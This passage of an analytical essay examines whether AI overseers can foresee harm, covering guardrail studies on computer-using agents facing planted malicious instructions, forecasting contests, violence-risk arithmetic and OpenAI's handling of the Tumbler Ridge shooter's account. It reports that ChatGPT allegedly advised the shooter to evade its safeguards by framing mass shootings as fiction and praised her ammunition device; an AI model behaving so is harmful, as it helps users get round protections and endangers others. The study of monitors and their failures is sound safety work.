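Of these systems, only automatic braking has a measured effect on how often the harm happens. Researchers can measure it by comparing millions of crashes, but biological attacks are so rare that counting them would reveal very little about whether classifiers prevent them. If an attack happened every ten years on average, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in any five-year period, even if classifiers had no effect.

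A high block rate in tests doesn't measure how much a detector reduces real attacks. Paid testers may be more skilled than a typical attacker, or less patient. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, and a customer turned away by one DNA provider can look for one that doesn't screen. The real effect could also be larger than the block rate would imply, since some people may never try if they expect to be caught. The open letter on DNA screening uses this deterrence argument to support keeping records of orders, which would let investigators trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer even if the screening software had missed it.

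## How far can today's AI foresee what an action will lead to?

Detectors for abuse images, DNA orders and weapons questions mostly recognise things similar to what people have already labelled. They help much less with an action that looks ordinary and is dangerous only because of what it leads to. To catch such an action, an overseer has to predict its consequences, or at least the few that matter. That seems to require a world model, though some overseers can do without one.

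### When an agent must have a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can reach a wide range of goals several steps away must have an internal model of its world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because the world is its own best model. On that view, an agent could simply learn which action works in which situation.

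The proof concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P, and the agent can always tell which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps in a set order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1, a competent agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect one.

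An observer can work out the probabilities in this world from a competent agent's choices. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. The observer offers the agent two goals: turn left and then have the door open at most 60 times in 100 tries, or turn right and then have it open more than 60 times. An agent that turns right has in effect bet that the door opens more than 60% of the time. The observer repeats the offer with higher numbers. If the agent still turns right at 65 but turns left at 75, the door probably opens about 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues show that an estimate of this kind satisfies

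error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try takes two steps, reaching the door and seeing whether it opens. 100 tries plus the first turn therefore make n = 201. With P = 70% and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 5 percentage points, and longer goals reduce it further. The observer estimated P from the agent's choices alone, so the agent must have learned it first, however its designers trained it.

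*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of their world and agents that choose partly at random. Neither theorem shows that an agent uses its knowledge to plan, so an agent could know what an action leads to and still choose badly.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If something happens only 0.1% of the time, the same formula allows an error of about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet this definition of competence without having learned that a rare disaster is possible. That is a serious problem for an overseer, whose job is mostly to prevent such disasters.

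The result does not hold for an agent that needs only its next step to go well. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could even roughly estimate the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chose perfectly. Similarly, a person can know that one lever works better than another without knowing how often either works.

An overseer with a narrow, short-range task is more like this second kind of agent. TCAS has to keep two aircraft apart for less than a minute, and it does so with a straight-line projection. Nothing in the theorem implies that it needs a richer model. An overseer that had to steer people away from every kind of harm over many steps, while letting them get on with their lives, would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent with such general abilities is at least as hard as learning an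 accurate model of the world it acts in.

This supports the full-foresight claim in one respect, since it suggests that broad oversight requires broad knowledge. But a world model can be very small. The one Richens and colleagues recovered in their experiments covered a world of 20 states and 5 actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also points out that a world model does not have to capture every aspect of its environment.

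### A guardrail that predicts before it permits

Researchers can test prediction on computer-using agents, AI systems that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Suppose such an agent replaces the computer's main copy of the programming language Python with a different version to get some code running. The code works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, perhaps so badly that someone has to reinstall the whole system. A guardrail that checked only the current screen would probably approve the change as a routine upgrade.

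Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a guardrail to catch such delayed harm. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns written safety policies into a list of rules.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. Another language model, which serves as the world model, reads the contents of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and its recent actions. It predicts what will change immediately and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
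4. The same model lists any rules that these results would break, and a formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail explains the risk, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else.

SafePred uses a world model to describe an action's later effects in words, for example that the action would be hard to reverse. It does not simulate the future one screen at a time, because Chen and colleagues consider long chains of predicted screens unreliable.

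Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two sets of tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. OS-Harm consists of everyday computer work in which the agent may encounter malicious instructions or make dangerous mistakes. WASP plants malicious instructions in pages on GitHub and Reddit. They compared SafePred with a general safety prompt and with HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail that checks actions against rules without predicting their results.

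| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The safety prompt made the agent safer but less useful, while SafePred improved both safety and usefulness. The evidence on delayed harm is weaker, however. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, and the unprotected agent already followed the rules in 93.2% of them. SafePred raised this to 100%, a difference of three tasks. With the safety prompt, the agent also followed the rules in all 44 tasks but finished only one.

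SafePred's advantage may also come as much from its advice as from its predictions. When Chen and colleagues had the guardrails label recorded WASP actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred labelled 90.6% correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. When they removed SafePred's explanations of risk, the agent still followed the rules in every long-term task but finished only 15.9% of them.

The size of the predicting model affected usefulness more than safety. The scores in the table come from Qwen3-Max, a large model. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller one, SafePred-8B, on about 1,500 predictions by larger models. With SafePred-8B, the agent followed the rules in 94% of OS-Harm tasks, keeping more than half of the safety improvement seen with Qwen3-Max, but finished only 23%, about the same as with no guardrail. These results may overstate the small model's ability, because its training examples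 also came from OS-Harm. Small models without the extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for danger.

### Forecasts that fail to make agents safer

Later in 2026, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) tested the same approach on newer models and found that the gains were much less consistent. It looked for failures at three points: how a forecast enters the agent's decision, how reliable the forecast is, and whether the agent uses it properly.

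One study tested how forecasts affect decisions by giving agents either no predictions, predictions as optional advice, or a binding check that could block an action. The agents worked on simulated office tasks with rules about access and privacy, and on simulated household tasks. In the main comparison, each language model served as both the agent and the predictor.

Predictions offered only as advice did little to improve safety. They lowered the office safety scores of two models and raised those of the other two by less than three points. No model requested a prediction in more than half of its office tasks, and one never requested any in its household tasks.

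The binding check had a larger effect, but not always a good one:

| Model | Office safety score, without and with the check | Office completion score, without and with the check | Household tasks finished with confirmed safety, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
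| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

All four models followed the office rules better with the check, but three finished fewer household tasks safely. With the check, the models also had to process about six times as much text for each office task and three times as much for each household task.

Zhao and colleagues found that AI models' forecasts of dangerous actions were often unreliable. They gave seven models recorded tasks and asked whether a particular action, up to five steps after the current one, would break a rule. Several models stayed fairly accurate overall but missed many more of the dangerous actions when they had to look beyond the current step.

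Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts to test whether agents used their content. In one test with Qwen3.5-27B, they kept the judgement of whether each action was risky but replaced the explanation with irrelevant text. Compared with genuine explanations, this raised the office safety score by 3.5 points but lowered the completion score by 10.5. In another test, they reversed the judgements, so the guardrail tended to block actions it had predicted were safe and allow those it had predicted were dangerous. The safety score reached 90.1, higher than with unaltered forecasts, but the completion score was only 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a measure of how much useful work the guardrail allows.

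Zhao and colleagues also replaced forecasts with trial runs. They carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the simulated office and told the agent what had happened. The agent then knew the action's immediate result almost for certain, but its safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. It still broke rules later in the task.

Some failures had little to do with how far ahead anyone could see. In one recorded case, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish something, and checked no further. In other cases, a defender of the full-foresight claim could fairly reply that the agent needed to see further ahead.

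In both studies, a check that could block actions improved rule-following on computer tasks, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. SafePred's largest gain came on WASP, where the unprotected agent broke the rules in nearly half the tasks and so had the most room to improve.

### From software agents to people

People are much harder to predict than software agents. SafePred has access to the agent's task, its plan and each action before it is carried out, and can request a different action as often as its settings allow. Researchers can also copy a simulated office and try an action there first. An overseer at a chemical shop sees one purchase and perhaps a false explanation, and nobody can copy the customer to find out what he will do next. The tests also end with the task, but a buyer may wait months before acting.

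A model of physical objects leaves out how people respond to each other. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the unforeseen consequences of AI's actions affect society as much as the physical world, so a guardrail's world model must include social life and what people think. An AI overseeing human actions would need such a model for most kinds of harm, though not for a few mainly physical ones such as aircraft collisions.

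SafePred's 99% score on OS-Harm therefore can't be used to estimate the share of bomb plots that a similar system would catch. The weaknesses probably carry over to real plots better than the scores do. If forecasts miss more of the dangers that are a few steps away in a simulated office, where the rules are written down, they are unlikely to do better at predicting what a stranger will do over the next six months. Officials can also ignore advice based on a forecast, or stop checking because the estimated risk is low.

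### AI against expert human forecasters

Forecasting contests give better evidence of whether AI can predict real events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat the bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question that summer.

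| Period | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked each person and bot individually.

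On another test, ForecastBench, several AI systems probably now forecast as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, July 2026). According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict.

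Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its article *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Another, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), gives superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI about 0.059. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

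The professionals and the bots in the Metaculus contest competed in the same season, so the reasonable complaint about old human forecasts does not apply there. The Brier scores date from around April 2026, before the July announcement. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, he reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first place.

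AI is therefore about as good as the best human forecasters at predicting many public events. An overseer, however, needs to know how an action changes the odds, such as how much more likely an attack becomes if a certain sale goes ahead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI. They are hard to score because the sale either happens or doesn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

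Ordinary forecasting scores are also a poor measure of how well someone predicts rare disasters. If a forecaster always puts the chance of an event at zero when it is really 0.1%, the mistake adds only 0.000001 to their Brier score on average. Someone could win a forecasting contest while treating every danger this unlikely as impossible, even though a 0.1% chance of a bomb attack would be an excellent reason to refuse a sale.

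AI forecasters also rely on public information. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one system on ForecastBench writes its own search queries, gathers recent material and combines forecasts from several models. This works well for questions about an election but less well for questions about a private customer who has never been in the news.

### Acting on a cautious estimate

An overseer may not need a confident forecast to make a sensible decision. Bengio and colleagues take this approach in their work on Scientist AI, a research programme that aims to build AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Their guardrail compares the risk of a named harmful event, H, with and without an answer by calculating

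Δ = log-odds of H if it answers − log-odds of H if it abstains

The system withholds an answer if Δ is at least a threshold α. An answer that lowers the risk counts as Δ = 0, so the system always gives it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to keep a certain chemical mixture stable, and H is a bomb attack by this user within a year. The system puts the probability of H at 0.01% if it abstains. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the answer would make no difference and a 10% chance that it would supply a missing step and raise the probability to 0.1%. The average is

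0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.019%

Using natural logarithms, Δ is about 0.64. A threshold of 0.3 blocks any answer that raises the odds of an attack by about 35% or more, so the system withholds this one. A system that acted only on the most likely explanation would have set Δ to zero and released the answer.

The cautious system cannot determine whether the user is dangerous, and it estimates that the answer would probably be harmless. It blocks the answer because it also takes the less likely explanation into account. Unlike a one-sided checker, it does not require proof that an answer is harmless, so it can release answers with a small estimated risk. Bengio and colleagues also recommend a threshold low enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

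Small increases in risk can add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds by 0.29, just under the threshold, and their effects add together, the odds of an attack become about 18 times as high. The probability would rise from 0.01% to about 0.18%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total risk. Designers could divide this limit among the answers or subtract each answer's risk from it. With a total limit of 0.6 and at most 20 answers, for example, each answer could raise the log-odds by at most 0.03. The researchers leave the details to future work.

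An overseer could also distort its forecasts to bring about results it prefers. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with a "disinterested" predictor, which is trained only to match the evidence and never rewarded for what its answers cause. They argue that this training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes large-scale harm, because such a predictor would have to underestimate the risk many times in a coordinated way.

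For example, they imagine harm to 100 chatbot users that depends on 100 misjudgements about each user. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Because real errors may not be independent, their theorem instead assumes a limit on how far training can favour dangerous predictors. They have not yet shown for any specific case that the resulting risk is small.

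The guarantee protects against hidden goals but not against gaps in the predictor's knowledge. If the training data contain no sign of a new way to make explosives, an honest predictor may wrongly estimate a low risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is a separate question whether the data contain enough information to recognise a danger. Their argument is mathematical, and they leave experimental tests to future work.

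### The pressure to loosen a threshold

A cautious system will block many harmless answers, and its operators will be tempted to raise the threshold. In the bomb example, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 would let the answer through. Each such answer adds 0.009 percentage points to the probability of an attack, so about 11,000 of them would cause one extra attack on average. The operators would hear complaints from thousands of users long before anyone could connect an attack with the change. A competitor with a looser threshold might also attract those users.

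This is a strong practical objection that the mathematics cannot remove. Bengio and colleagues treat the limit on total risk as a value judgement for designers, so a company could choose a very lax one. However, they require the system to use explicit, audited criteria to decide what to release. An auditor could then see if a company had raised the threshold, whereas retraining a chatbot to refuse less often would be harder to detect. But an audit can't prevent such changes unless someone has the power to act on it. A regulator could also set the threshold itself, so that a company losing customers could not change it.

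Better prediction would also reduce the pressure. If the system could tell which users lacked the missing step, it could release nine of every ten such answers and withhold only the dangerous one, which would remove 90% of the complaints without adding risk. Anthropic did something similar when it made its weapons classifiers refuse fewer harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues suggest that guardrails could adjust their thresholds to the circumstances. This might prevent some needless blocks, but an operator could also loosen the thresholds whenever users complained.

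## Can AI tell that a person is about to commit violence?

Chatbot companies already scan conversations for signs that a user intends to hurt someone, and their staff decide which cases to report to the police. They have to set a threshold for how strong the signs must be. If they report on weaker signs, they miss fewer real plans, but police also go to the homes of more harmless people. The choice is especially hard because almost no users are planning an attack.

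### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 120 of whom are planning an attack. An automated detector flags 99% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then judge 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users to be threats.

| Group | Planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
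| Flagged by the detector | 119 | 1.2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Kept after review | 107 | 12,000 | 1 in 113 |

This detector is far better than most real ones, and the reviewers are good too. Even so, 112 of every 113 people left at the end have no plan to hurt anyone. The general formula is

precision = b·d ÷ (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. For half of the detector's flags to be right, f would have to fall to about one in ten million, which is 10,000 times lower than 0.1%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch only one more planner, so nearly all the possible improvement lies in reducing false alarms.

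Reviewers would also need about 100,000 hours to read 1.2 million flags at five minutes each, which is a year's work for some 55 people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. The reviewers' 1% error rate is probably optimistic as well, because they read the same words as the detector, and the harmless conversations it wrongly flagged are the ones that look most like real plans.

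The same detector's flags would be right much more often if it were used only on people already under suspicion. Suppose the police receive reports about 10,000 people who have made threats, and 100 of them are planning violence. The detector would flag 99 planners and about 10 others, so about 91% of its flags would be right. A tip from a frightened relative can therefore raise this percentage more than a large improvement in the software.

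### Predicting what one person will do

Courts and hospitals have tried to predict violence for decades, usually with questionnaires that score facts such as a person's age and past offences. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel et al., 2012) combined studies of 24,827 people. The tools designed to predict violence typically flagged 92% of the people who became violent, but also about 64% of those who did not. Among people rated as a moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit violence, compared with 9% of those rated as a low risk.

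Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools were better at identifying people who posed little danger than people who would be violent, and that courts should not detain anyone based on a score alone. Even the 41% depends on how common reoffending was in the studies, where nearly a quarter of people offended again. A tool with the same error rates would flag about 770 million of the hypothetical chatbot's 1.2 billion users.

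More elaborate software has not always done better. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested COMPAS, a commercial program used in US courts that can draw on 137 facts about a defendant. Its predictions of whether someone would offend again within two years were correct about 65% of the time. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did just as well.

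The Fragile Families Challenge asked a similar question about ordinary lives. Salganik and colleagues described it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. Their score was

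R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model ÷ squared errors of always guessing the average)

A perfect model would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

These models came before today's AI, so their scores don't show how well AI could do now. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, trained a model similar to a language model on detailed Danish records of health, work and income. When they tested it on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within four years, it correctly predicted the outcome for about 78% of them. But a person's medical history is much stronger evidence of whether they will die than a survey is of whether they will lose their home.

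To find out why the Fragile Families predictions had failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They separate the error that remains even for the best possible predictor from the error caused by a predictor's failure to learn:

expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is the outcome, X is the information available and f(X) is the prediction. A more intelligent predictor can reduce only the second term. If 1,000 people write equally angry messages and one of them attacks somebody, the best estimate anyone could make from the messages alone is 0.1% for each person. A better estimate requires new information, such as whether one of them has just bought a gun.

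Intelligence can still help an overseer obtain that information. A capable chatbot could ask an angry user a well-chosen question, and a capable investigator might know which records to check. Chat logs can also contain statements of what a person intends to do, which the Fragile Families data lacked. If someone types a name, a place and a date, the overseer only has to judge whether the person means it.

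### How OpenAI reviews conversations

Many users learned only in August 2025 that people at OpenAI might read their conversations and pass them to the police. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, describes the angry reaction. The company gave a fuller account in April 2026, in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

1. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked terms, flag a conversation or an account.
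2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. Staff investigate the most serious cases in more depth and assess the risk using structured criteria.
4. If the conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

The software scans conversations at scale, but people make most of the judgements about them. OpenAI explains that automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user meant. Some risks appear only across several conversations that each look harmless. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI's post does not give the structured criteria or any error rates, so outsiders cannot check how well the reviewers judge.

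### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. After the shooting, the company's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, describing what had happened. According to O'Leary (2026), reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to report it to the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

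OpenAI's staff did not all agree about the account holder's messages. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. McIntyre's (2026) *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* reports that the people suing OpenAI say two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm.

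There is a dispute over why the company rejected that advice. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September 2026 by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part in it.

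Whichever version of events is right, software without superhuman intelligence picked out one troubling account from an enormous number in June 2025, eight months in advance. The hard part was deciding what the messages meant and whether they justified calling the police. If the plaintiffs are right, people of ordinary intelligence also recognised the danger, and a more intelligent detector would have helped only if managers had been more willing to act on its warnings.

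The threshold may have been the problem. A rule that requires "imminent" planning excludes most early warnings, which leave the most time to prevent an attack. A shooting in February 2026 was not imminent in June 2025 in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's managers could therefore have applied their rule correctly and still made a disastrous decision.

The reviewers' decision is hard to judge fairly in hindsight without knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming that summer and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. If there were 1,000 such accounts and only one attack, the signs were weak, even though they look obvious now. A referral also might not have stopped her. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had an opportunity to alert the authorities and potentially prevent the shooting, but the police would still have needed grounds to act.

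OpenAI's detection did fail after the ban. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and O'Leary says that the company's system for spotting banned users who return missed it. OpenAI discovered the account only after her name became public. The company had already identified her as dangerous, but it banned her without telling anyone and so lost track of her.

ChatGPT may also have made her plans harder to spot. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises reports in *Mother Jones* that the chatbot advised her to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also reportedly praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed, and later suggested improvements. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered her chat logs to be released on 8 December, except for conversations about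 weapons and explosives. Outsiders can then begin to judge how clear the signs were.

### Changed criteria and new referrals

After the shooting, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the risk imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

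Global News repeatedly asked when the changes had taken effect, but OpenAI did not answer. The date matters because, according to the letter, OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which would have been before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use before the shooting, rechecking old bans could have brought her account to light in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later asked for a similar review, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year. Such a review would require staff to reread the files, but not better forecasting.

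Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the arrest warrant, describes how a referral from OpenAI led to an arrest in Florida. Nobody had to guess at a hidden plan, because the suspect, a 25-year-old financial analyst, had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He wrote that he would wait for her outside her gym with flowers, and that if she refused to take him back he would shoot her and then himself. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, reviewers read them, and the company reported them to the FBI, which passed them to the local sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her.

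He pleaded guilty to three charges. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) reports that he received eight years of probation. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's process can find a real threat, though nobody can know whether he would have carried it out. It was also unusually easy to recognise because he had named the victim, the method and the deadline.

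A referral can lead to detention, as a case in Brazil shows. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's information reached Brazil's justice ministry through the FBI. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether a question from ChatGPT had prompted a remark, and that can greatly change how the remark reads.

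OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and said these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

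The number of referrals doesn't show how many people planning violence were referred, since two hundred referrals could include 150 of them or only two. It also doesn't show how many OpenAI missed. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To help readers judge accuracy, the report would need to include what the police found after each referral and how often users cleared by reviewers later turned out to be dangerous.

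### The case for a lower threshold

A simple calculation can justify reporting many people who are probably harmless. Let p be the probability that a user will attack, s the chance that a referral prevents the attack, L the harm the attack would do, and C the harm of referring someone harmless. A referral does more good than harm on average when

p > C ÷ (C + s·L)

Suppose that one attack is as bad as 1,000 mistaken police visits, and that referrals prevent half of the attacks. The threshold for reporting someone is then a 1 in 501 chance that they are planning an attack, or about 0.2%. In the invented example, 1 in 113 of the people left after review was a planner, well above this threshold. Reporting all of them would therefore make sense, since it would prevent about 53 attacks and cause 12,000 mistaken visits.

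Giansante argues that companies should not choose the threshold for themselves. Canadian law requires banks to report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have a duty to report patients who pose a serious threat. AI companies have no comparable obligation. She argues that their incentives will favour inaction as long as they face no consequences for staying silent. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from them.

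Some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want the courts to hold OpenAI to a duty that therapists already have. According to McIntyre, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, cites a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people threatened by their patients. He argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and has asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. The comparison is partly reasonable, since people do confide in chatbots. But a chatbot company monitors so many strangers that even a tiny error rate affects thousands of them, whereas a therapist has a few dozen patients and knows them personally.

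### The case against

The calculation is only as reliable as its value for C. If a mistaken referral often led to weeks in detention, as the Brazilian one would have if the farmer is innocent, C might be ten times as large. The threshold would then rise to about 2%, and the average person left after review in the invented example would fall below it, even though the detector and the reviewers were as accurate as before. However intelligent the overseer is, it cannot settle how many wrongful detentions a society should accept to prevent one murder.

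Some mistaken referrals could also be dangerous. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* mentions the fear of "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. Someone could try to cause this by typing threats into another person's account.

Scanning affects the privacy of everyone whose conversations the software reads, including the vast majority who are never reported. Governments are also asking for more of this material. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI says governments made 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. These requests are separate from the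 company's own referrals, but a user worried about being reported may not care whether the company or a government started the process.

Worried users may stop writing down their thoughts. Huxiu objects that people who need help might hide the thoughts that would show they need it. If half of the 120 planners in the invented example kept their plans to themselves, the same detector and reviewers would find about 53 planners instead of 107. Many people who have violent thoughts but would never act on them would also lose a place to talk about them. OpenAI tries to limit this effect by not reporting users who threaten only themselves.

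Companies may also report too many people to protect themselves. A missed attack can bring dozens of lawsuits, or even a criminal investigation. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Someone the police visit by mistake is much less likely to sue. A legal duty to report that punished only missed attacks would make this imbalance worse.

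An independent body could reduce some of these problems. Giansante reports that Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone notified the police. These experts would have no product to protect. If the law let them check whether a user owned a gun or had a history of violence, they would also have better data than the company's reviewers, who see little beyond the chats.

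Responses milder than a police referral can justify a lower threshold. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. Unlike closing an account, an alert reaches someone who knows the user. In Tumbler Ridge, the user opened another account after the first was closed.

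## Can an overseer judge a plan it could not have made?

An overseer has much less to recognise when a user follows dangerous advice without understanding it than when a user tells a chatbot about a planned shooting. Suppose a landowner asks a very capable AI how to clear the algae from a lake, and the AI recommends adding a modified microbe to the water. If the microbe would spread downstream and kill the fish there, the landowner and a weaker overseer may both know too little biology to foresee it. The landowner has no bad intentions to detect, and every purchase could be legal.

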